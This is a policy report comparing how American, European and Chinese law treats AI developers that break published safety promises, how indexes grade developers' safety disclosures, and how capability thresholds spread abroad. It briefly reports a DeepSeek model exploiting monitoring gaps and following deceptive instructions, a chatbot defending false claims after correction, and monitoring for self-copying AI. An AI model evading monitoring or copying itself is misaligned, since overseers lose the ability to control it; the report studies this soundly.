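In a 2021 case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, a federal appeals court held that a company may mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. A developer therefore couldn't protect itself by writing that it "might" fail to follow its safety policy if it had already failed to do so.

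#### People who get hurt

The poisoning victims could sue for negligence. They would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused their injuries. Causation could be the hardest to prove, because the developer would blame the criminal and argue that other models or a textbook would have given the same help.

The broken promise would help the victims show carelessness. American courts often let juries see a company's internal safety rules. California's Supreme Court allowed such evidence in *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968). But a company's rules don't automatically set the legal standard. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), where a customer had slipped on a puddle, the Indiana Supreme Court ruled that the jury should not have measured the store's care against the store's own manual. The court didn't want to discourage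 companies from setting stricter rules for themselves than the law requires.

These cases concern police driving and wet floors. No American court is known to have decided whether a frontier safety framework is evidence of an AI developer's duty of care, so applying these cases to the example is a legal inference.

The victims could also argue that the model is a defective product. A federal judge in Florida let such a claim go ahead in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, over the suicide of a teenager who used a companion chatbot, but the parties settled before trial. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of another teenager allege that OpenAI loosened its written rules on conversations about self-harm. This case is closer to the example because the parents use the company's own rules against it. Xin and colleagues (2026) discuss both suits in *我们还是理性人吗？* as part of a wider American dispute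 over AI companions.

A California jury found Meta negligent in March 2026 for how it designed Instagram, according to Sarah Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*. Juries are evidently willing to hold technology companies responsible for design choices, but the harm Instagram did to one of its users is much easier to trace to the company than a crime by a stranger.

### The European developer

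#### If nobody gets hurt

The AI Office could fine the French developer under the AI Act if the model has systemic risk and the missing filter breaches the company's duties. The broken promise alone wouldn't justify a fine.

European consumer law covers safety promises more directly, because the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading claims about the extent of a company's commitments, among other things. Much as in the United States, the authorities would have to show that the claim was likely to affect consumers' decisions. In France, a court can set the fine at up to 10% of the company's average annual turnover, in proportion to what the company gained. At least in theory, a French developer could therefore pay more than an American developer for a first misleading statement. No known French or EU case has applied these rules to a frontier AI developer's safety policy.

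#### If people get hurt

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Lawyers disagreed about whether the older directive, from 1985, covered software.

The victims would have to prove that the model was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts consider how the company presented the product, so the victims could cite the published sentence as a reason to expect a filter.

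Several other rules favour the victims:

- If the company refuses to disclose evidence after a court order, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- A court can also presume a defect, or the causal link, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victims show that it is likely.
- The criminal's part in the harm doesn't reduce the developer's liability if a defect also caused it.
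- Damages have no upper limit, and the company can't exclude its liability in the terms of use.

The developer could still mount a serious defence by arguing that its model only gave advice. The directive doesn't count information as a product, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper containing harmful health advice wasn't a defective product. The victims would answer that the defect was the missing filter, which is part of the software, and the courts have yet to settle the question.

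The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property and data. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company couldn't use it to recover money it lost because a model helped hackers break into its computers.

#### Open-source models in Europe

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist or university that publishes a model for free is usually exempt. The exemption doesn't cover a company that charges for the software, or that takes personal data in return and uses it for more than improving the software's security and compatibility.

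A company like Mistral, which gives away the weights of some models and sells access to others, falls between these cases. It could argue that the free downloads are separate from its business, but a court might conclude that it gives weights away to attract paying customers. The licence also matters, because a model that people may download but not use commercially isn't free and open-source under the directive.

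If another company builds an exempt model into its own commercial product, people harmed by the product can sue that company but not the model's original developer. That company therefore has a reason to ask what the developer tested, even when the developer has no legal reason to answer.

#### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue over an AI provider's fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume a link between the provider's fault and the system's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

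The withdrawal probably matters less for broken safety promises than it may seem, because the presumption covered only breaches of duties laid down in law, and a voluntary promise on a website isn't one. Without the directive, victims who want to prove fault have to rely on national law. In France, that means the Civil Code's general rule that anyone who causes damage through fault must repair it. A French judge could treat the broken promise as evidence of fault, but wouldn't have to.

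### The Chinese developer

#### Regulators before courts

A Chinese developer that breaks a safety promise faces little risk in court if nobody gets hurt, but more from officials. Under the rules for generative AI, the internet regulator can warn the company, order it to fix the problem or suspend the service. It also uses the filing system to decide which services may launch. Fines under the revised Cybersecurity Law reach 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious failures.

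These penalties punish breaches of official rules, so a company that broke its promise about biological weapons but met every official standard might not have violated any. The nearest Chinese equivalent of American deception law is the ban on false or misleading commercial promotion in the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which the market regulator enforces with fines of up to 2 million yuan. It isn't clear that a safety policy counts as commercial promotion. Companies worry more about regulators' power to suspend a service than about either fine, and regulators can use that power whether or not a company has promised anything.

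#### The Supreme People's Court's opinion

On 7 September 2026 China's Supreme People's Court published an opinion with 24 articles on how judges should decide AI disputes (*最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》*, 2026). Sarah Zhao, a lawyer, explains that the opinion guides courts in applying existing laws and doesn't create new law, though it has considerable authority in practice.

Under Article 3, a person harmed by AI must prove fault unless a law provides otherwise. Judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system is, how great the potential risks are, what the developer did to prevent harm and what was technically possible. Sarah Zhao reports that the court did not want heavy liability to discourage innovation while the industry is young.

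The court treats physical products more strictly. In *规则转译* (2026), the law professor Sun Haoliang explains that self-driving cars fall under product liability because they can injure people directly, while generative AI mainly produces information and normally falls under fault liability. Medical and financial uses raise the standard of care, but liability still depends on fault. This distinction works well for a chatbot that spreads a false rumour, but less well for one that explains how to poison people. Unlike the French victims, the Chinese victims would have to prove carelessness.

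The published sentence would help them do so because it shows that the company knew about the danger and considered a filter both useful and feasible, two of the things a judge should consider under Article 3. Sun also notes that if a company holds the relevant data and refuses without good reason to hand it over, the court can presume that the other side's claim is true, which would help the victims with evidence.

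Article 7 would help poisoning victims less. It makes a provider liable if its model produces content that harms someone's reputation, privacy or similar rights and the provider doesn't act promptly after the victim complains. *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance* (Lv, 2026) quotes the court's reasoning that providers can't check every answer in advance. People can complain about a false rumour once they see it, but a poisoning victim learns about the model's answer too late for a complaint to help. However, *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (Jiang, 2026) reports that members of the court's judicial committee said companies that ignore obvious infringements could still be liable under the Civil Code.

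#### Open-source models in China

The opinion also has a clause for developers who provide, free and open-source, "some of the code modules" needed to build AI software. If they publicly explain the modules' functions and safety risks, a court may find them not liable when someone else uses the modules to infringe another person's rights. The opinion's drafters reason that such developers earn nothing from the licence and can't control what others do with the code, according to Yicai's *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (2026).

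In *最高院出台新规*, the lawyer You Yunting (2026) checked the licences of DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B. All four disclaim liability, but none describes what the model is for or how it could be dangerous. You Yunting doubts that such licences are enough and expects the companies to change them soon. That may be too pessimistic, because the clause requires a public explanation but doesn't say that it has to be in the licence, so a good model card could also meet the requirement.

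The clause may not protect the developer in the example at all. A complete set of model weights may be more than "some of the code modules". The clause is also in the part of the opinion about intellectual property, so a judge might not apply it to a poisoning. Where the exemption doesn't apply, judges should still consider an open-source developer's safety measures and disclosures and reduce its liability where appropriate. Zhao Jingwu, a law professor at Beihang University, told Guangming Online (*开源创新能有多大容错空间？*, 2026) that these factors help a court decide whether the developer took reasonable care.

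### The three cases side by side

| Developer | Who can act | What they must prove | What it may cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | The FTC | A claim likely to mislead customers about something that matters to them | Usually an order first, and large penalties for breaking it |
| American | Investors | A false or misleading statement in the prospectus that matters to investors | Up to the fall in the share price below the offer price |
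| American | Victims | Carelessness or a defect, and that it caused their injuries | Damages, possibly including punitive damages |
| French | Consumer authorities | A misleading claim likely to affect consumers' decisions | Up to 10% of average annual turnover |
| French | Victims | A defect that caused their injuries | Damages without an upper limit |
| Chinese | Regulators | A breach of official rules | Fines, or suspension of the service |
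| Chinese | Victims | Fault that caused their injuries | Damages |

### Does liability make promises vaguer?

A company's lawyer has good reasons to prefer vague promises. In 2012 investors sued Hewlett-Packard after its chief executive broke the company's ethics code. A federal appeals court rejected their claim in 2017 because the code expressed aspirations, which investors couldn't treat as statements of fact. A court would probably treat "We aim to release our models responsibly" as an aspiration too, but it might not treat the sentence about Level 3 as one. Similarly, under the EU's directive on unfair practices, a company that breaks a code of conduct it has signed up to misleads consumers only if the commitment is "firm and is capable of being verified".

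This shows that companies have an incentive to be vague, but not that they act on it. The most obvious possible example is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its general promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Anthropic cited competition, and there is no public evidence that liability played a part. Anthropic also keeps its voluntary policy separate from its California compliance framework, but that may be only because the policy covers more than the law does.

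Securities law seems to have made Anthropic's warnings more explicit. Before the filing, the commentary site The State of AI argued that a frank prospectus would give hostile lawyers a document to use against the company. Anthropic's registration statement still has more than 90 pages on risks, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, and it warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company also announced in an amended version that it had reached its threshold for AI research.

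Liability could make developers more open about dangers but vaguer about what they will do about them. Investors are more likely to win a lawsuit over a danger the company hid than over one it described, so a prospectus tends to list many risks. But a company can't break a promise it never made, so it may make fewer commitments.

The opposite view is that a written policy protects a company by showing that it took care. A Chinese case gives this some support. *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (宋 and 王, 2026) describes how a chatbot gave a man surnamed Liang false information about university admissions in early 2025 and kept defending it when he corrected the error. The Hangzhou Internet Court rejected his claim, partly because the provider had warned users about errors and taken reasonable steps to make answers more accurate. But a Chinese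 court held the provider liable in another case, in which a chatbot made up criminal charges, so precautions don't guarantee protection. Both cases concerned false information, not a promise about dangerous capabilities.

How much a policy protects a company also depends on the country. Evidence of care helps a company in China and in American negligence cases, because the victim has to prove fault. It helps much less under the European directive, which can make even a careful company pay. Test records might still help a European developer show that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

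In each country the protection depends on following the policy. The three developers in the example wrote down the danger and the remedy and then released the model without the remedy, so their policies would be useful evidence for the victims. A cautious lawyer might reasonably advise a company to take strong precautions, keep detailed private records and promise little in public, but this would leave outsiders with less to check.

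By contrast, the Chinese open-source clause rewards public disclosure. DeepSeek published its risk policy on 3 December 2026, just under three months after the court's opinion of 7 September, but the timing alone doesn't show that the opinion influenced DeepSeek. The model cards promised in the policy could help the company qualify for protection under the clause. A company can satisfy the clause by describing a model's risks, without promising to withhold any model.

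Developers can reduce their legal risk without being vague by stating exceptions precisely and announcing any change before they act on it. If the three developers had publicly withdrawn their promise a month before the release, regulators and investors would have had a much weaker case that the companies misled anyone. The poisoning victims would have lost some useful evidence but could still have sued over the missing filter.

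## What counts of published safety information show

Outsiders who compare AI developers mostly rely on what the developers publish, so a company that follows legal advice to say little in public will tend to rank poorly. The research firm SemiAnalysis, the Future of Life Institute and the non-profit SaferAI have each quantified what companies publish. Their figures are a better guide to how open companies are than to how safe the companies' models are.

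### SemiAnalysis's count of Chinese releases

SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. It found published safety test results that it could match to a specific model for 31 releases, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report.

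Only nine releases (1.1%) had such results at or before launch. For the other 22, the results came out after launch, which is a bigger problem with open weights. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably came with some safety information, but no test result for that specific model.

The total of 857 releases works out at about 95 per company in less than six years, or more than one a month. No company builds a new flagship that often, so the total almost certainly includes many small, specialised or slightly updated versions. If a company releases one large model and nine smaller versions of it, and publishes tests only for the large one, it scores 10% in a count like this, even though it tested the model most likely to be dangerous.

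Starting in 2021 also lowers the figure, because that was two years before Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework and before China had rules for generative AI. A figure for 2026 alone would better show what Chinese companies do now.

Still, the companies' record doesn't look good even on generous assumptions. If only one release in ten was a flagship (about 86 in total), and all 31 releases with results were flagships, the companies would have published results for about 36% of their flagships, and for about 10% by launch day.

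SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese releases, so its study has no American or European figure to compare with the 3.6%. Anthropic and OpenAI publish system cards with their main models, so an American count limited to flagships would probably be much higher, though one that included every small model might not be.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) does compare regions. The July 2026 edition grades five American companies, three Chinese ones and Mistral on 37 indicators in six domains:

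- **Risk assessment:** tests for dangerous capabilities, including tests by outsiders.
- **Current harms:** results on public safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, serious incidents and military use.
- **Safety frameworks:** how the company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk.
- **Existential safety:** plans and research for controlling much more capable AI.
- **Governance and accountability:** company structure and protection for whistleblowers.
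- **Information sharing:** openness about models and incidents, voluntary pledges and positions on regulation.

The institute's staff collected evidence from public sources and a 35-question survey until 3 June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Zhipu answered the survey, but xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. They included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

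The table compares the overall scores with those in the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Scores run from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Company | Home | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
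| Meta | United States | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | United States | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | China | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | France | Not graded | 0.33 (F) |

Each region has one company with a failing grade, and Mistral ranks last even though it operates under the strictest AI law of the three regions. It got an F in every domain except information sharing, where it got a D-. This is partly because it discloses little, but its models also did poorly on safety benchmarks, and reviewers found it the most dismissive of all the companies about frontier risk.

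Small changes between editions of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index mean little. OpenAI's letter grade fell because its score dropped by 0.03, and it is still listed as a C+ in one place in the July 2026 report. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, two of the eight reviewers left, one joined, and the institute added two indicators, on incidents and military use. DeepSeek failed in the *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), got a D that December and failed again in July 2026. In December the institute gave DeepSeek credit for its work on standards and for employees who spoke more openly about frontier risks, but the company had still published no framework.

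Some of the grades are also out of date. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let a leading British AI safety institute test its latest model in September. DeepSeek has since published its risk policy. If the reviewers graded both companies again today, Anthropic might do a little worse on outside testing, and DeepSeek should do better on safety frameworks.

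### Where the gap between the regions is widest

The domain grades are more informative than the overall scores. This table converts the July letter grades back into numbers and averages them by region. The averages are rough, and slightly low for every region because the letter grades were rounded down.

| Domain | Five American companies | Three Chinese companies | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
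| Current harms | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Existential safety | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Information sharing | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The American and Chinese averages are almost the same for current harms, but far apart in most of the other domains. The December grades show a similar pattern, with averages of about 1.5 and 1.2 for current harms. This domain depends least on what companies disclose, because outsiders can run safety benchmarks on any model they can access. Much of the gap between American and Chinese companies therefore seems to come from differences in what they publish.

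These results do not show that Chinese models are as safe as American ones. The benchmarks mostly test for ordinary bad behaviour, such as harmful or dishonest answers, and provide little evidence of whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Reviewers also marked American companies down for lawsuits over suicides and other harms, which are more likely to become public when a company has many users who can easily sue.

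All three Chinese companies got an F in risk assessment because the reviewers had almost nothing to assess. An F can mean that a company doesn't test for dangerous capabilities or that it tests but doesn't publish the results. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It also has to assume that what companies officially report is true, which helps companies that publish a lot.

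### Credit for following Chinese rules

The Future of Life Institute has tried to avoid judging Chinese companies purely by Western habits. It gives reviewers a summary of Chinese law and standards for each domain, and suggests that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their regulators expect different things. In December 2025 it wrote that Chinese rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents, along with voluntary national standards, gave Chinese companies "stronger baseline accountability for some indicators" than Western companies.

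The tone was less friendly by July, when the Future of Life Institute wrote that the ratings of Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflected Chinese regulation "rather than independent safety leadership". It also criticised the "complete passivity" of companies that leave existential safety entirely to the government.

These two views are compatible. A labelling law makes every Chinese chatbot a bit more accountable, but it doesn't show that a particular company has thought about loss of control. The Index has no rule for how much credit a company should get for obeying the law, so each reviewer has to decide. The same problem will soon affect American companies, because California, New York and Illinois now require some of what the Index used to reward as voluntary.

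The July report also gives Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek the same three recommendations, word for word. The reviewers probably had too little information about each company to be more specific.

### SaferAI's scores for published frameworks

SaferAI looked only at companies that had published a frontier safety framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave reasons, quotations from the framework and suggestions for improvement for each of the 780 scores.

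Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. But a company that adopted the best practice found among its peers on every criterion would score 54%, which Stelling and colleagues call the "peer ceiling".

Suppose, for example, that there are only two criteria, weighted equally. Company A scores 80% on the first and 0% on the second, for an average of 40%. Company B scores 0% and 60%, for an average of 30%. Taking the better score on each criterion gives (80 + 60) ÷ 2 = 70%, although neither company averages more than 40%.

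| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance, which includes who decides, who audits and what the board does. Companies can copy much of this from older industries, so a low score is hard to excuse. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic described something like an executive risk officer in detail. The ceiling for risk analysis is low because no company does it well. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.

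The median score of 18% is low, but it measures a very young practice against industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural at this stage. The ceiling is more useful than the median because it counts only promises that at least one company has already made. A company at the median could triple its score without inventing anything new, though adopting all of these practices at once might cost more than any company has been willing to spend.

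The scores measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. A company could therefore raise its score by rewriting its framework without changing what it does. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the current frameworks are more useful for helping companies improve their own risk management than for helping outsiders hold those companies to account.

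SaferAI's scores also don't independently confirm the Index. The institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its safety frameworks domain and received evidence from SaferAI, although the institute's own reviewers did the grading. Anthropic's lead in both is therefore not surprising.

### What counts of publications miss

A count of publications leaves out everything companies write for officials, including Chinese filings and the reports that signatories of the EU Code send to the AI Office. Mistral could have written a good framework for the AI Office and still have scored an F. An official who can read these documents could grade some companies much more accurately than the institute's reviewers can, though probably not on frontier risks in China, where the filing tests don't cover weapons or loss of control.

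A count of what developers publish also leaves out results from outside testers. CAICT, for example, has run a safety benchmark since April 2024 with help from the industry alliance, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

A Chinese safety group has also tested DeepSeek's latest model, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The group found better safety controls than in earlier versions, but the model could still exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. These findings are more informative than most companies' own disclosures.

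A company can also be open about one subject but not another. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of a wider index of AI companies' transparency, quotes DeepSeek as saying that its web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not added them on purpose. This is unusually frank about training data, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether the model is dangerous.

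Publishing test results doesn't make a model safer by itself. Moonshot's decision to cut data about hacking from Kimi K3.1 Pro would not affect a count like SemiAnalysis's unless the company also published a test result. If companies come to care about their rank, some may put more effort into documents than into safeguards, because documents are cheaper.

### The gap between regions and the spread within them

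In the July Index, the American companies average 1.78, the Chinese companies 0.74 and Mistral 0.33. The American companies' lead over the Chinese companies grew from 0.83 points in December to 1.04 in July, but the July Index used a different panel and new indicators, so the increase may not be real.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind account for most of the American lead. Without them, the American average would be 0.99, not far above the Chinese average. xAI scores lower than both Zhipu and Alibaba. The spread among American companies, from 0.65 to 2.66, is about twice the gap between the American and Chinese averages. Whether a developer is one of the three companies that had a framework before the Seoul summit is therefore a better guide to its grade than whether it is American.

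The Chinese companies in the Index are much closer together, from 0.47 to 0.88. The real spread in China could be wider, because the Index covers only three of the nine companies that SemiAnalysis looked at and leaves out large developers such as ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot. SemiAnalysis's total of 31 doesn't show the spread either, because it isn't broken down by company.

Mistral is the only European company in the Index, so the Index can't show how much European developers differ from one another. The institute chose companies mainly by how capable their models were, but it also wanted at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. It grades them all by the same standards, whatever their size. Mistral's F fairly describes what Mistral has published, but it isn't a grade for European developers in general.

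These numbers are evidence against the idea that national law decides how much a company publishes. Anthropic and xAI are subject to the same American laws and are two points apart, while Mistral has the strictest regulator and the lowest score. Law explains more of the Chinese results, since Chinese companies give their test records to a regulator that keeps them confidential. DeepSeek has now promised to summarise its test results in a model card for every general-purpose model. If it keeps that promise, its share in a count like SemiAnalysis's will rise quickly, even if it was already running the same tests privately.

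## Whether capability thresholds can be adopted elsewhere

Companies outside the United States can adopt capability thresholds, since a few already have. G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Naver in South Korea published frameworks after the Seoul summit, although Naver has since replaced its framework with a rather different one. Whether many others will follow depends on why most developers outside America have never written such a framework.

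### Five explanations and what each predicts

The cases so far suggest five explanations. Each is easy to support with an example, so the table also lists what would count against it.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Culture:** "safety" means different things in different countries | Chinese companies worry about other dangers, and companies from one country write similar documents | A Chinese company picks the same severe risks as American ones, or companies from one country differ widely |
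| **The regulator as main reader** | Companies that report to a regulator publish little, and rewrite their documents when the law changes | Companies publish thresholds that no regulator asked for |
| **Liability** | Companies that are easiest to sue promise the least | Those companies make the most precise promises |
| **Distance from the frontier** | Companies write a framework when their models get close to the best | Companies far behind write one, or companies near the front don't |
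| **Open weights** | Companies that release weights write no framework, or one about the decision to release | They promise the same monitoring as companies with closed models |

### The cultural argument

Some Chinese industry insiders say their companies reduce AI risks in their own way and that nobody should judge them by Western standards, according to The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism*. The China Media Project also believes that China and the West mean different things by safety, but finds this alarming.

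The China Media Project disputes the belief that Chinese and Western developers are converging. Singer, for example, saw a "surprising consensus" between them in the Chinese pledge of December 2024. The China Media Project replies that ten of the seventeen companies behind the pledge also contributed to the national standard for generative AI, so the standard is probably a fair guide to what those companies meant by safety. A set of sample test questions, marketed as a supplement to the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

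The China Media Project then tested three Chinese models: Zhipu's GLM-4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. It asked each in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving the culture of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named no programmes and replied that the government was working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Qwen3 named some but also promoted the government's own initiatives. Zhipu's model, when asked about democratisation in Taiwan, denied that there had been any.

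If the China Media Project is right, a Chinese company could copy the layout of Anthropic's policy but draw political red lines, and its safety team could spend most of its time on forbidden opinions. Western readers would then wrongly assume from the familiar layout that the company shared their worries.

A newer version of the argument concerns human control. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech discusses an essay that the Communist Party's main theory journal had published the day before. The essay suggests that the party is leaning towards a broad idea of human control, which includes preserving people's judgement and power. Western debates focus more on the danger from superintelligence.

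The chatbot test is good evidence that Chinese companies train their models to follow political rules, as the law requires. It's weak evidence about what else those companies consider dangerous, because it involved only a few questions and none was about weapons or loss of control. The cultural argument only rules out thresholds if the political meaning of anquan leaves no room for catastrophic risk. TC260's frameworks show that there is some room, as do two other examples:

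- A central government white paper warned about the combination of AI and chemicals that have both civilian and military uses. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes it as apparently the first document of its kind to do so.
- CAICT, the state research academy behind the pledge, tested fifteen Chinese models for their ability to write harmful code and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code, which is close to what American testers try to measure.

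Some Chinese insiders also give a less cultural reason for the lack of safety work. Tu Jinhao, a former DeepSeek researcher, said the drive to catch up with the United States had pushed safety work aside and that most computing power went into training models, according to tech360.tv's *Chinese AI Companies Defend Their Safety Practices Amid Western Criticism*. An American start-up trying to catch up with its competitors might well make the same choice.

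### A proposal to fit thresholds into China's emergency system

James Zhang, Miles Kodama and colleagues argue that capability thresholds already suit Chinese policy. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, first presented in 2025, they propose that regulators make the thresholds compulsory.

Zhang and colleagues start from the way China's leaders classify AI accidents. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 put AI security incidents on the same list as earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, Xi called for early risk warning and emergency response for AI. China's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of an emergency into four phases, and Zhang and colleagues suggest what AI developers and others could do in each.

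| Phase | Examples of measures for AI |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Set capability thresholds and the safeguards for each; share information about threats; open a direct channel to the authorities |
| Monitoring and early warning | Test models regularly for dangerous abilities; watch for suspicious requests; look for AI systems that copy themselves onto other computers |
| Response and rescue | Restrict or suspend access to the model; fix the fault; report the incident |
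| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigate without looking for someone to blame; update the safety policy; practise with simulated incidents |

Thresholds belong to the first two phases, since setting them is part of preparation and testing against them gives early warning. Zhang and colleagues compare this to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes, which only limit losses.

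TC260 already uses the four phases in its guidelines for AI incidents, but these don't explicitly cover frontier risks. The proposal would fill that gap mostly by extending existing rules:

1. **Filing documents.** Providers already have to keep records on their training data, labelling and plans for monitoring. They would add a frontier safety framework with several thresholds above the current model's level, and the extra safeguards for each.
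2. **Filing tests.** The standard GB/T 45654 already requires tests for 31 risks. Regulators would add tests for dangerous capabilities, perhaps the set that Shanghai AI Laboratory uses, and companies would report the results.
3. **The thresholds themselves.** Regulators could let companies choose their own, as California does, or require particular safeguards at fixed levels.
4. **A future AI law.** The legislature could turn these duties into law. A draft by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences already includes a duty to assess and manage risks before and after launch.

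Suppose a company files a chatbot with a regulator, and the chatbot can't yet give much help to someone who wants to grow a virus. The company's framework lists two higher levels of ability in biology and the safeguards it will add at each. When its next model reaches the first level, the regulator only has to check whether the promised safeguards are in place, and the two sides don't have to argue about what the safeguards should be.

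The proposal is practical because Chinese regulators already make companies run thousands of test questions before launch, so a few more tests would add little burden. But it would share the filing system's gaps in covering internal use and open weights, and the framework would be another record that the public never sees. Zhang and colleagues concede that companies could underreport problems, that government rules could become rigid, and that thresholds work less well against unforeseen dangers.

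They see a precedent in a TC260 document from February 2024, which told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks and mentioned AI that copies itself, writes malware or makes biological or chemical weapons. But TC260's draft national standard from May 2024 did not specify these risks, according to *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The final standard also omits them. Because TC260 had suitable wording and did not use it, the precedent is also a reason for doubt.

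Chinese authorities can act fast. Early in 2026, an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments. Regulators soon restricted it at state-owned companies and government agencies, and the national computer emergency team warned that it might delete emails and important business data. But the authorities were reacting to a product that people already used, which is easier than making companies prepare for a model that doesn't exist yet.

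### G42 and Naver

G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has adopted most of the American format. Its *Frontier AI Safety Framework* sets thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks and links them to four levels of safeguards for deployment and four for security. At the second deployment level, G42 monitors use in real time and filters prompts. At the third, it adds red-teaming and releases the model in stages. The framework mentions possible open-source release only at the lowest security level.

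G42 is less clear about whether its thresholds cover AI that acts on its own. Its announcement of the framework includes "autonomous decision-making risks" among the thresholds, but its online summary lists autonomous operation only as something it may add later. G42 also promises yearly external reviews and a public transparency report.

G42 had help with its framework from METR and SaferAI, which had both worked on such frameworks for years. When Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve frameworks, G42's came third with 24%, ahead of seven of the nine American ones. SaferAI was partly grading its own work, as it discloses, so the exact rank deserves some caution.

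Naver, which runs South Korea's best-known search engine, published its first framework in June 2024, less than a month after the Seoul summit. NAVER's *AI Safety Framework* (2024) covered the risks of loss of control and misuse. For loss of control, Naver aimed to test its most advanced models every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. It planned to estimate performance partly from the computing power used in training. These rules set when to test a model, but not which result would be unacceptable.

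To address misuse, Naver sorted its systems by purpose and by how much they needed safeguards. If a system had a special purpose, such as one relevant to biochemical weapons, and a high need for safeguards, Naver's rule was "Do not deploy AI systems". Naver also wanted to test its models with Korean data, because it believed that local culture affects a model's safety. It combined this concern with one about extinction-level dangers, which it described as the "severe disempowerment of the human species".

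In July 2026 Naver replaced this document with NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), which grades services instead of models.

| | G42 | Naver, 2024 | Naver, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Biological weapons and cyberattacks | Loss of control and misuse | Harm to life and safety, economic harm, unjust discrimination |
| What the company grades | The model's abilities | The model's performance and the system's purpose | The service's field, reach and likely impact |
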